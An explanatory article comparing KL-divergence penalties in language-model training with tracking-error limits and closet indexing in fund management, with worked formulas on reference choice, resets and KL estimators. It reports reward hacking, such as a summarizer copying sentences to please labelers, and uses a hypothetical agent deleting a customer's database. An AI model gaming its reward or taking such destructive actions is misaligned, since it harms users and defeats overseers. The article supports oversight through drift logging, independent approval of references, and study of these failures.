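# Holding AI Agents to a Default and Charging for Deviations: Lessons from Active-Risk Budgets and Closet Indexing

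## The idea and the terms it borrows from fund management

A deviation penalty is a charge on an agent for departing from a default. AI developers use such charges in training, most often to keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself while it learns to score well on some measure. Investors have a similar but older arrangement with fund managers, in which the manager tries to beat a market index and the investor limits how far the fund may stray from it. In both settings, the developer or investor expects that the agent can improve on the default, fears that it can also do harm, and cannot quickly tell which is happening.

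### A model and a manager

An early AI example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI researchers tried to get the language model GPT-2 to write better summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. No formula measures how good a summary is, so they asked people to pick the best of four candidates and trained a second model, the reward model, on those picks to score any summary. They then adjusted GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. But they subtracted a charge from each score, and the charge grew with the output's probability under the new model relative to its probability under the original GPT-2. A summary that the original would hardly ever have written therefore needed a much higher score to offset the charge.

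Suppose a pension fund hires a manager to beat an index of Asian shares, with a tracking error of at most 4%. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between the fund's return and the index's return. A limit of 4% means, roughly, that the gap should exceed four percentage points in only one year out of three. The manager may buy what she likes within that limit.

The 4% figure is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (Jorion, 2003) describes it as the typical setup for managers asked to beat a benchmark. The pensions magazine IPE reported one search in which a Benelux pension fund with 250 million euros to invest in Asian and Pacific shares asked for a tracking error between 2% and 6%. The fund presumably set the lower bound to avoid paying an active manager for a copy of the index.

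### The common formula

Both cases fit one template:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance}(\text{agent},\ \text{baseline})$$

The first term is the reward the agent can expect on average. The baseline is the standard of comparison for the agent's behavior, here the original GPT-2 or the index. The distance is zero when the agent does exactly what the baseline would do, and it grows as their behavior diverges. The coefficient β (beta) is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of distance. Doubling β doubles the penalty for every departure, and at β = 0 the baseline has no effect. The formula does not show allocation, which is how the agent distributes its distance. A model can use it up on a few odd words or spread it thinly over a long text, and a fund manager can put all of hers into one large bet.

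In AI training the agent is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, given the text "The film was", a language model might assign 30% to "wonderful" and 5% to "dreadful" as the next word. The reference policy is the baseline model, such as the original GPT-2 in OpenAI's experiment. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers today mostly use a version of the model already trained to follow instructions as the reference, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.

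The usual distance between the two is the KL divergence. For each thing the new policy might do, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average, weighting by the new probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here π is the new policy and ρ is the reference. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the reference chooses between two replies with a fair coin and the new policy picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Lambert notes that people call this a distance only colloquially, and the example shows one reason, which is that swapping the two policies changes the result to 0.51 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which deals with agents that act over many steps, also averages over the situations that the new policy reaches.

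With these pieces the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used is easy to read. For a prompt x and an output y, training maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score. They set β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had also scaled the scores so that one unit was one standard deviation among the original model's own outputs, which makes the price concrete. At β = 0.1, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was under GPT-2 loses 0.23 units. One that has become a million times as probable loses about 1.4. That is cheaper than it sounds, since a summary could run to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) and small shifts at each token multiply.

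The formula has hardly changed since. It appears in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adds that in practice the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the output, while the penalty for deviating applies to each token. Other methods keep the formula's structure but replace its parts. An impact penalty, for instance, penalizes an agent for leaving the world different from how a default action would have left it.

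### Why a price and a cap can come to the same thing

The pension fund in the example capped deviations, whereas Ziegler and colleagues penalized their summarizer for them. A cap and a penalty often have the same result.

Suppose each nat of departure from the reference adds less to a model's reward than the one before, with the first adding 1.0, the second 0.6, the third 0.3 and the fourth 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) With a penalty of 0.2 per nat, each of the first three nats adds more reward than the penalty takes away, but the fourth does not, so training settles at three. If a cap of three nats replaces the penalty, training again settles at three, because every nat up to the cap adds reward. For any penalty rate there is a cap that gives the same result, and a binding cap has an implicit penalty rate, equal to the extra reward per nat that loosening it slightly would allow.

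A cap limits the total departure from the default without setting a penalty per nat. A fixed penalty per nat lets the total vary, so the two models behave differently when the benefit of departing changes. If the fourth nat turns out to add 0.25, the model with the penalty moves on to four nats, while the capped model stays at three. If the third nat turns out to add only 0.15, the model with the penalty stops at two, while the capped model still goes to three.

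Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same penalty coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore varied β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The targets were 6 nats for a model that continued stories in vivid language and 10 nats for one that continued them cheerfully. This adjustment did more than cap the divergence, since it also increased it when the model had stayed too close to GPT-2.

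Fund researchers make the same translation in the other direction, from a limit to a price. In *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026) calculate the implicit cost of a tracking-error limit, which is the expected return a fund gives up at the margin because the limit binds. In their model, the best tracking error is inversely proportional to the investor's risk aversion, which is a price on risk. They describe the cap as one way for institutions to enforce similar restraint.

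A cap imposes no charge on deviations when it does not bind. Norway's Ministry of Finance allows the country's sovereign wealth fund an expected tracking error of 1.25 percentage points. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs the fund, reports in *Risk management* that the fund's expected tracking error was 0.4 points at the end of 2025, so something other than the ministry's limit was keeping it close to its index.

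### How each side keeps score

The reward in the template is usually a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. For example, OpenAI's reward model predicted which summary a paid labeler would pick, which is close to, but not the same as, which summary is good. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve what it stands for. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) gives preventing reward hacking as the reason for the KL penalty, and gibberish as the typical symptom. Lambert's examples of over-optimized models include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer.

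Reward hacking can be harder to identify in real cases. Even with the penalty switched on, Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer learned to copy whole sentences, 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. Copying did help keep the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the original GPT-2. Whether the copying counts as reward hacking depends on what one wanted from a summary.

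In fund management, the baseline is the benchmark, an index such as the MSCI Asia Pacific that the client names when hiring the manager. Tracking error measures how much the gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's varies. The Growth Fund of America, the largest American equity fund at the end of 2009, had a tracking error of 4.4%. A fund that beat its index by exactly one percentage point every year would have a tracking error of zero, which matters for the comparison with AI.

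Active share looks at holdings instead. Petajisto (2013), in *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance*, defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences between the fund's weights and the index's weights:

$$\text{active share} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left| w_{\text{fund},i} - w_{\text{index},i} \right|$$

If an index is split evenly between two stocks and a fund holds 70% of one and 30% of the other, the fund's active share is 20%. The Growth Fund of America had an active share of 54%, so investing $100 in it was equivalent to investing $100 in the S&P 500 index and adding $54 of bets on some stocks and $54 of bets against others. A fund with a higher active share can have a much lower tracking error. One fund Petajisto examined had an active share of 93% but a tracking error of only 5.4%, because its bets were spread across industries. Another had an active share of 65% and a tracking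 error of 12.9%.

The information ratio is the expected return above the benchmark divided by tracking error, or how much extra return the client gets for each unit of departure from the benchmark. In a search reported by IPE, a Swiss pension fund wanted to beat its European index by 1.5 percentage points a year after fees, with a tracking error of 6 to 8 points. That is an information ratio of about 0.19 to 0.25.

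A closet index fund is one that its manager sells as active but keeps close to the benchmark. In *Costs and performance of potential closet index funds*, a study for the European Union's securities regulator, Danieli, Harris and Pichini (2020) treat the practice as a form of misconduct.

### The correspondence and its limits

| Fund management | Training a language model | What the pair shares |
|---|---|---|
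| Index | Reference policy | The default from which someone measures departures |
| Tracking error | KL divergence, or another distance | The size of the departure |
| Risk aversion | β | The cost of departing further |
| Tracking-error limit | KL target | The total departure allowed or aimed at |
| Closet index fund | Model that training barely moves | The expense of an active agent with the results of the default |

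The entries in each column come from that field's own literature. Pairing the columns is this reference's own analysis, as are the objections that follow, except where a source is named. Both fields arrived at the language of prices separately, which supports the pairing a little. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution", and Alankar and colleagues call the implicit cost of a tracking-error limit a shadow price.

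The terms in the second row match only loosely, because tracking error compares results while KL divergence compares choices. KL divergence is closer to active share. It can rise by many nats when a model rewords its answers without changing their substance, much as a fund can replace half its stocks with others that rise and fall with them.

Clients can also buy the index, through an index fund. Petajisto lists two index funds that charged 0.12% and 0.09% a year in 2009, while the closet indexers in his sample charged 1.05% on average over 1990–2009. Their investors paid roughly ten times as much for much the same portfolio. And the index is a demanding default. Danieli and colleagues summarize the economist William Sharpe's argument that if active funds together hold the whole market, they must earn the market's return before costs and less after costs.

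A reference policy is just the model training happened to start from, so it lacks that standing and may be poor at the task. Labelers preferred Ziegler and colleagues' trained summarizer to the original GPT-2 in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 91% on news. A reference is worth staying near because it is fluent and captures in general terms what a reasonable response looks like. A developer whose model barely changes in training has wasted the run, but she already owned the baseline and nobody has misled her about it.

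A fund manager also has interests of her own. Alankar and colleagues argue that a chief investment officer with a tracking-error budget of 5% will sensibly stay well below it, because a large loss can get the officer fired and the budget does not compensate for that risk. They present the resulting drift back toward the benchmark as a behavioral hypothesis consistent with their data, and all of them work for Janus Henderson, which sells strategies of the type they recommend. The incentive is still plausible. OpenAI's setup has no equivalent, because GPT-2 did not respond to the penalty as a manager responds to a contract. The penalty was part of the calculation that changed the model's parameters, and the policy was the result. If such a model stays very close to its reference, the cause is probably the size of the penalty, the reward or the training procedure.

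The deepest difference is in the reward. NBIM's *strategy 25 close out report* puts the Norwegian fund's lead over its index at 0.24 percentage points a year since inception. Some of that lead may be luck, and a few good years are weak evidence of skill, but the return is itself what the fund is trying to earn. A proxy reward only stands in for the real goal. It can be wrong in a consistent direction, and then optimizing it harder makes things worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL limit "a last-resort hedge", which bounds the damage a bad proxy can do but does not improve the proxy.

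The two charges exist for partly different reasons. A client who knew a manager's skill exactly would still limit tracking error, because large swings against the index are unwelcome in themselves. A developer with a perfect reward would need β much less, though perhaps still somewhat. Ziegler and colleagues wanted their penalty to keep the model where the reward model's scores were valid, but also to keep its outputs varied and, in the story tasks, coherent, a quality they had not asked labelers to judge.

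Recent practice fits this reading. Lambert says the KL penalty is still the most popular safeguard against over-optimization when the reward is a model of human preferences. Developers have often dropped it where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the 2026 training recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

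## Which baseline the agent is held to

Ziegler and colleagues held their summarizer to the original GPT-2. Developers now have more candidates because they save copies of a language model at several stages of training: pretraining on a large body of text, then usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning. A copy from any stage can serve as the reference, and the agent is not penalized for keeping that copy's behavior, including its faults. Impact penalties use other defaults, such as doing nothing.

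### The candidates

As a baseline, a raw pretrained model permits the widest range of behavior. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from one when it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, which the researchers traced to pretraining on several languages. A penalty for deviating from the raw model does little to correct behavior already present in that model. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a separate reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly reduced performance.

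The usual reference today is the supervised fine-tuned model. Penalizing deviation from it preserves the policy's ability to follow instructions and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained to judge. The policy also inherits the style and limits of the example answers used in fine-tuning. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that have not been fine-tuned. Its experiments started from a small model that could already reason coherently, and a light penalty kept training stable and the outputs varied.

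Many training runs use the current policy as a second baseline. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues describe the common arrangement. A KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model is meant to discourage reward hacking, and a clip on how far each update may move from the current policy is meant to keep training stable. The clip doesn't limit total movement across updates.

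Developers can also use the best checkpoint so far as the baseline. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained a mathematics model until its scores on AIME problems outside the training set peaked and were about to fall, even though its training reward was still rising. They then resumed training from that checkpoint and penalized deviations from it. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly. Using the peak checkpoint preserves the gains from training, but it also makes any bad habits missed by the one test used to select it part of the default.

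A running average moves the reference a little at every step. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update it by

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and η is a number slightly below one. The average preserves the recent past and gradually forgets the original. Their simplified equations also imply something about drift. If the reward keeps pushing in one direction with constant force, the gap between model and average settles at a fixed size and the two move on together, at a fraction of the speed they would have without a penalty:

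$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

Here α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to a change in that direction. With η at 0.99 and αβλ at 0.01, the penalty halves the speed. It never brings the model to a stop. (If αβλ exceeds 1 + η, the gap itself swings back and forth and grows.)

Zhang and Ba report large gains with a moving reference over a fixed one. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that the model answered with the help of a search engine, the score rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. They changed how they estimated the KL divergence at the same time, so the moving reference may account for only part of the gains.

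### Why a poor reference limits the result

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each answer y, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \rho(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

It multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that an answer with zero probability under the reference therefore stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a word zero probability, but the probability of a whole answer can still be extremely small.

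Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. The factor for the good answer is then about 22,000. The best policy writes that answer 96% of the time if the reference writes it once in a thousand tries, but only 2% of the time if the reference writes it once in a million. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the 2% to 99.8%, but it would give the same boost to any rare answer that the proxy reward overrates. A developer with a good reference can therefore keep β high, while one with a poor reference has to accept either a weak result or weak protection against the proxy's errors. In practice, a poor reference is a bigger problem than the formula suggests, because the model learns only from answers it samples and may never sample a one-in-a-million answer.

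Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make this condition explicit. They write that a KL penalty can produce a good policy from a flawed reward if the reference performs well enough, and they study tasks where no such reference exists. One of their examples of a flawed reward is average traffic speed, which cars can raise by blocking a highway's on-ramps. Their method can use a mediocre reference, even one that nobody would want the agent to stay near. People compare what the agent does under the proxy reward with what the reference does, and the method learns a correction to the reward from their choices, mainly by lowering it for behavior they disliked.

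### What resets do to the price

A fixed reference can also become a poor one during training, once the model has improved well beyond it. The NVIDIA team trained for about 16,000 GPU-hours at a β of only 0.0001, but the penalty still came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. The team responded with reference resets, copying a recent version of the model into the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving. After the first reset they kept the rest of the setup the same, and the scores, which had been falling, began to rise again. They also cleared the optimizer's record of earlier updates at each reset, which may account for some of the recovery. DeepSeek instead replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

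Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what resets do to the optimum. Training first converges to the solution above. That solution then becomes the reference for the second round, and so on:

$$\pi_1 \propto \rho\, e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \rho\, e^{2r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_k \propto \rho\, e^{r/(\beta/k)}$$

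Running k rounds with penalty weight β has the same optimum as running one round with weight β/k. Ten rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01, and the effective weight falls toward zero as the rounds continue. A strict penalty in every round therefore puts no limit on drift over time.

The one-in-a-million answer shows how easily an observer could miss this. Its probability is 2% after one round at β = 0.1 and 99.8% after a second. The first round's policy is 0.19 nats from its reference and the second round's is 3.8 nats from its own, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from the original model. The two rounds sum to less than a third of that total because KL divergences from successive rounds do not simply add up.

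R1-Zero is a real example of training over many rounds. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, in 26 rounds of 400, with a β of 0.001. This gives an effective β of about 0.00004, which is only a rough estimate because 400 steps may not be enough to reach each round's optimum.

### A test of resets

On its own, the β/k result implies that resets have the same effect as lowering β, which takes less work. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets do anything more, using TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true preferences and trained a second reward model on its choices to serve as the proxy reward. This let them compare the proxy score with the "true" score. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a standard answer, with the penalty for deviation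 tuned separately for each method. It includes their runs on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano was the judge.

| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
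| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On TL;DR, resets helped three models a good deal and made no difference to the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. No smaller β with a fixed reference did as well. The most direct comparison was between a β of 0.3 with five resets and a β of 0.06 with none. The proxy scores were roughly equal after 1,200 steps, as the β/k result predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty from β to β/2, β/3 and so on at the points where a reset would have come. That beat a constant penalty but did worse than resets.

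Their explanation is based on how sharply the reward changes around the trained policy. If a tiny change in the policy makes the proxy score collapse, the high score is likely to be an error in the reward model, because people's real preferences probably do not change so abruptly between nearly identical answers. In the TL;DR runs, the reward rose quickly after each reset and leveled off before the policy settled into a flatter region, where the reward model agreed better with the gold model. The next round started from that region, and the penalty kept the policy near it. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this explanation.

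The mathematical argument behind the explanation assumes continuous actions, but text is discrete. The argument also doesn't rule out regions that are flat and wrong. However, when the researchers penalized sharpness directly, without any reference, the method beat both a fixed reference and resets on AlpacaFarm at all three model sizes, which gives the mechanism some support.

It is less clear why resets did so little on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with three separately trained starting models and reward models. Resets lost to a fixed reference in two of them (22.3% to 25.1% and 27.1% to 27.6%) and won in the third (42.4% to 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. The length of the runs may matter too. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, which left time for only two resets if the researchers reset every 200 steps, their default.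 A developer could reasonably try resets, but should not count on them to make up for a weak reward model.

### Who picks a fund's benchmark

In the searches that IPE reported, the client named the index. Since 1993 the Securities and Exchange Commission has required American mutual funds to compare their returns with "an appropriate broad-based securities market index", but has let them choose the index.

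Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost a third of the diversified American stock funds he studied named an index that did not match their style, meaning the size of the companies they held and whether they favored growth stocks or cheap "value" stocks. Investors still moved money according to performance against the named index, after he controlled for measures that fit the fund better. Sensoy concluded that the pattern was consistent with funds choosing the index strategically to attract money.

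Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2019), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, compared holdings instead of styles. For 1,216 American stock funds between 1991 and 2015, they calculated each fund's active share against 21 common indexes and treated the index with the lowest active share as the best match. The best match differed from the named benchmark 67% of the time, but often only slightly. They counted a discrepancy only when the two indexes had an active share of more than 60% against each other, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. In the average month, 26% of funds had a discrepancy.

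Those funds beat their named benchmarks by 0.66 percentage points a year but trailed the indexes that best matched them by 0.84. The best-matching indexes were mostly riskier and had earned about 1.5 points a year more than the named benchmarks. Investors only partly allowed for this difference. When a named benchmark made a fund's performance look one point better, the fund attracted as much new money as it would have from a real improvement of 0.54 points.

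A wrong benchmark also distorts the measure of how far a fund deviates. In the most common discrepancy, a fund named the Russell 2000 as its benchmark, but its holdings were closest to the S&P 600 Growth. Those two indexes have an active share of 77% against each other, so a fund that copied the S&P 600 Growth and named the Russell 2000 would look very active.

There is stronger evidence for how many funds have mismatched benchmarks than for which funds do. When Cremers and colleagues applied Sensoy's method to their own sample, it flagged 23% of funds, while their own method flagged 26%. But only about 22% of the funds flagged by either method were flagged by both. For bond funds, *Credit Where It's Not Due* reports that active funds beat their chosen benchmarks by 3% over 36 months, and attributes all of that outperformance to the choice of benchmark.

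Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, found that funds with mismatched benchmarks held 45% of assets in 2008 but 27% in 2020, mostly because specialized funds switched to an index that fit them. But funds also changed benchmarks in ways that made their past performance look better. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts*, collected benchmark changes from prospectuses by hand and found funds adding indexes with low past returns and dropping ones with high past returns. Funds with high fees or poor performance did this more often, and they attracted additional money afterwards. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi suggest that regulators let funds change benchmarks for the future but require them to compare past returns with the benchmark they named at the time.

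### What to fix before training starts

A language model does not choose its reference, so its developer is the one who may be tempted to change the reference to make the model look more restrained than it is. I know of no case where a developer has done this.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA reset the reference to get better scores, but a reset for any reason returns the recorded distance to zero. If a safety team or an outside evaluator relies on that distance, someone other than the people running the training should approve the first reference and the rule for replacing it. A fixed schedule like DeepSeek's is easy to check afterwards. Resets by judgment, like NVIDIA's, can respond to trouble, but they tend to come just after scores have dropped, so the log should give the reason for each one and identify the copy that became the new default.

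Mullally and Rossi's rule would have the developer report each round's drift against the reference in force at the time. That is not enough for a trained model, as the jump from 4 nats to 13.8 in the example shows. The developer also needs to keep the original model and measure the current one against it at every reset, which takes little more than running the stored copy over a sample of recent outputs. A large total drift from the original does not prove harm, because a model that has learned a great deal will also have moved a long way. A hard cap on the total would bring back the limit that the resets were meant to remove, so a sensible alternative is to set in advance a level at which training pauses and people examine what has changed.

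## How distance from the baseline is measured

Developers usually compare a trained model with the original using one number, the KL divergence, measured in nats. Because this is an average, it can stay small even if the model becomes thousands of times more likely to do something rare and harmful. It is also estimated from sampled text, and some common ways of computing it push training in the wrong direction. Investors have a similar problem with funds and often use two measures together.

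### The two directions of KL divergence

Researchers call the KL divergence in the usual penalty the reverse KL. It averages over what the new policy does. The forward KL swaps the two policies and averages over what the reference does:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_y \rho(y)\,\log\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Reverse KL is large when the new policy often does things the reference hardly ever did, and forward KL is large when the new policy has dropped things the reference often did. Suppose a model answers half of all medical questions with advice and half with a referral to a doctor. If training removes the referrals, the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, but the forward KL is infinite. If training instead adds, in 1% of answers, a behavior the reference never showed, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL is 0.01 nats. Lambert uses the usual term "mode covering" for minimizing forward KL, which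 requires the model to spread its probability over everything its target does, and "mode seeking" for minimizing reverse KL, which allows the model to concentrate its probability on one thing the target does.

Developers mostly penalize reverse KL, partly for a practical reason that Liu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (2026). Reverse KL needs samples from the new policy, which reinforcement learning produces anyway, while forward KL needs samples from the reference.

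An infinite penalty for behavior that has zero probability under the baseline rarely applies to a language model, because the model gives almost every text some probability. The case that matters is a behavior that goes from extremely rare to merely uncommon.

### A rare harm and a common fault

Suppose an agent reaches a point in its work where it could delete a customer's database. The reference does so once in a million times, and the trained agent does so 1% of the time. The reverse KL at this decision has two terms, one for deleting and one for carrying on as normal:

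$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} = 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

At another point the reference forgets to save its work 10% of the time, and training cuts this to 0.1%:

$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{0.1} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9} = -0.005 + 0.104 = 0.100 \text{ nats}$$

The penalty for fixing the common fault is therefore slightly higher than the penalty for the new danger. Forward KL is worse still as a guard. The measure that separates the two cases is the chi-squared divergence, which squares each change in probability and divides by the reference's probability:

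$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \frac{(\pi(y)-\rho(y))^2}{\rho(y)}$$

| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the database, from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Forgetting to save, from 10% to 0.1% | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.11 |

Deletion has become 10,000 times as likely. KL takes the logarithm of that ratio, which is 9.2, and multiplies it by 1%, the share of cases in which the agent deletes anything. Chi-squared multiplies the ratio itself by 1%. Neither measure accounts for how bad a deletion is.

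With a β of 0.1, a small mistake in the proxy reward is enough to produce the dangerous agent. If the proxy scores deletion 0.92 units above carrying on, the best policy under the penalty deletes the database 1% of the time. In the units that Ziegler and colleagues used, 0.92 is less than one standard deviation of the original model's scores. With β doubled to 0.2, the same mistake raises deletion to only one in ten thousand. But doubling β also weakens the repair, since a reward advantage that would have cut the forgetting to 0.1% now leaves it at about 1%. Penalizing the average log-ratio is therefore a weak protection against rare, severe acts, and strengthening it by raising β also reduces ordinary improvements.

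### Estimating the distance from sampled text

The sums above had two terms, but for a language model the sum would run over every possible text, so developers estimate it from samples. The new model generates an output, both models assign a probability to each token, and developers add up the logs of the ratios between the new model's probabilities and the reference's. If the new model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 and the reference gave them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the log-ratios would be 0.22, 0.69 and 0, for a total of 0.92. The average of these totals over many outputs estimates the reverse KL.

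This simple estimate is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes that it can even be negative, although the true KL divergence never is. The paper proposes reducing the noise with a method called Rao-Blackwellization. At each step, the models give a probability for every possible next token, so one can compute the exact average log-ratio for that step instead of using only the token that was sampled. The remaining noise comes only from sampling the text that precedes each step.

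Most training code uses one of three simpler formulas. Write δ for the reference's probability of a sampled output divided by the new policy's. Then

$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta$$

The first is the plain log-ratio. In the earlier example, the reference picks each of two replies half the time and the new policy picks the first 90% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.37 nats.

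| Estimator | Value on the first reply | Value on the second reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, and k3 is never negative. Liu and colleagues show that k3, despite its reputation, is not always less noisy than k1 when the two policies are far apart. In the coin example it is slightly noisier.

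The larger problem is that training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases the penalty fastest. Programmers can subtract the estimate from the reward and let reinforcement learning make heavily penalized outputs less likely, or they can add the formula to the training loss and let the software differentiate it. Liu and colleagues show that either way, training pushes down the probability of each sampled output with some strength (a negative strength pushes it up). The last column uses their formulas to calculate the pull back toward a fair coin in the coin example, measured as the change in the penalty per unit of the first reply's log-odds. The exact reverse KL gives 0.20.

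| Method | Strength | First reply | Second reply | Net pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/ρ) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k2 as a loss | log(π/ρ) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.20 |
| k3 as a loss | 1 − ρ/π | 0.44 | −4.00 | 0.40 |

With k1 as a loss, training pushes every output down equally hard, regardless of the reference. These pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one, so k1 provides no restraint even though its value is right. Using k2 as the loss gives the right gradient, despite its wrong value. When Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with k1 as a loss and a β of 0.5, the run was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

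GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, uses k3 as a loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL rather than the reverse KL, as Zhang and Ba also derive. In the coin example, the resulting pull toward the reference is twice as strong as it should be. In the database example, it is only about a ninth as strong as the reverse KL would give, because the push against a sampled deletion can never exceed 1, however much more likely the deletion has become, whereas the log-ratio gives 9.2. A developer who chose k3 because it measures reverse KL accurately would therefore get less protection against the rare harm than the formula in the paper implies.

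Liu and colleagues treat a whole reply as a single action. Most code applies the formulas token by token, and a loss then includes each token's own log-ratio but leaves out the effect of an early token on later departures. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, take the divergence of the whole sequence as the target. Of the four combinations they study (k1 and k3, each in the reward or as a loss), only k1 in the reward has the correct gradient. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried, and with k1 as a loss several runs became unstable. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 as a loss, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At a β of 0.05, its average advantage over k3 as a loss for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on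 college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

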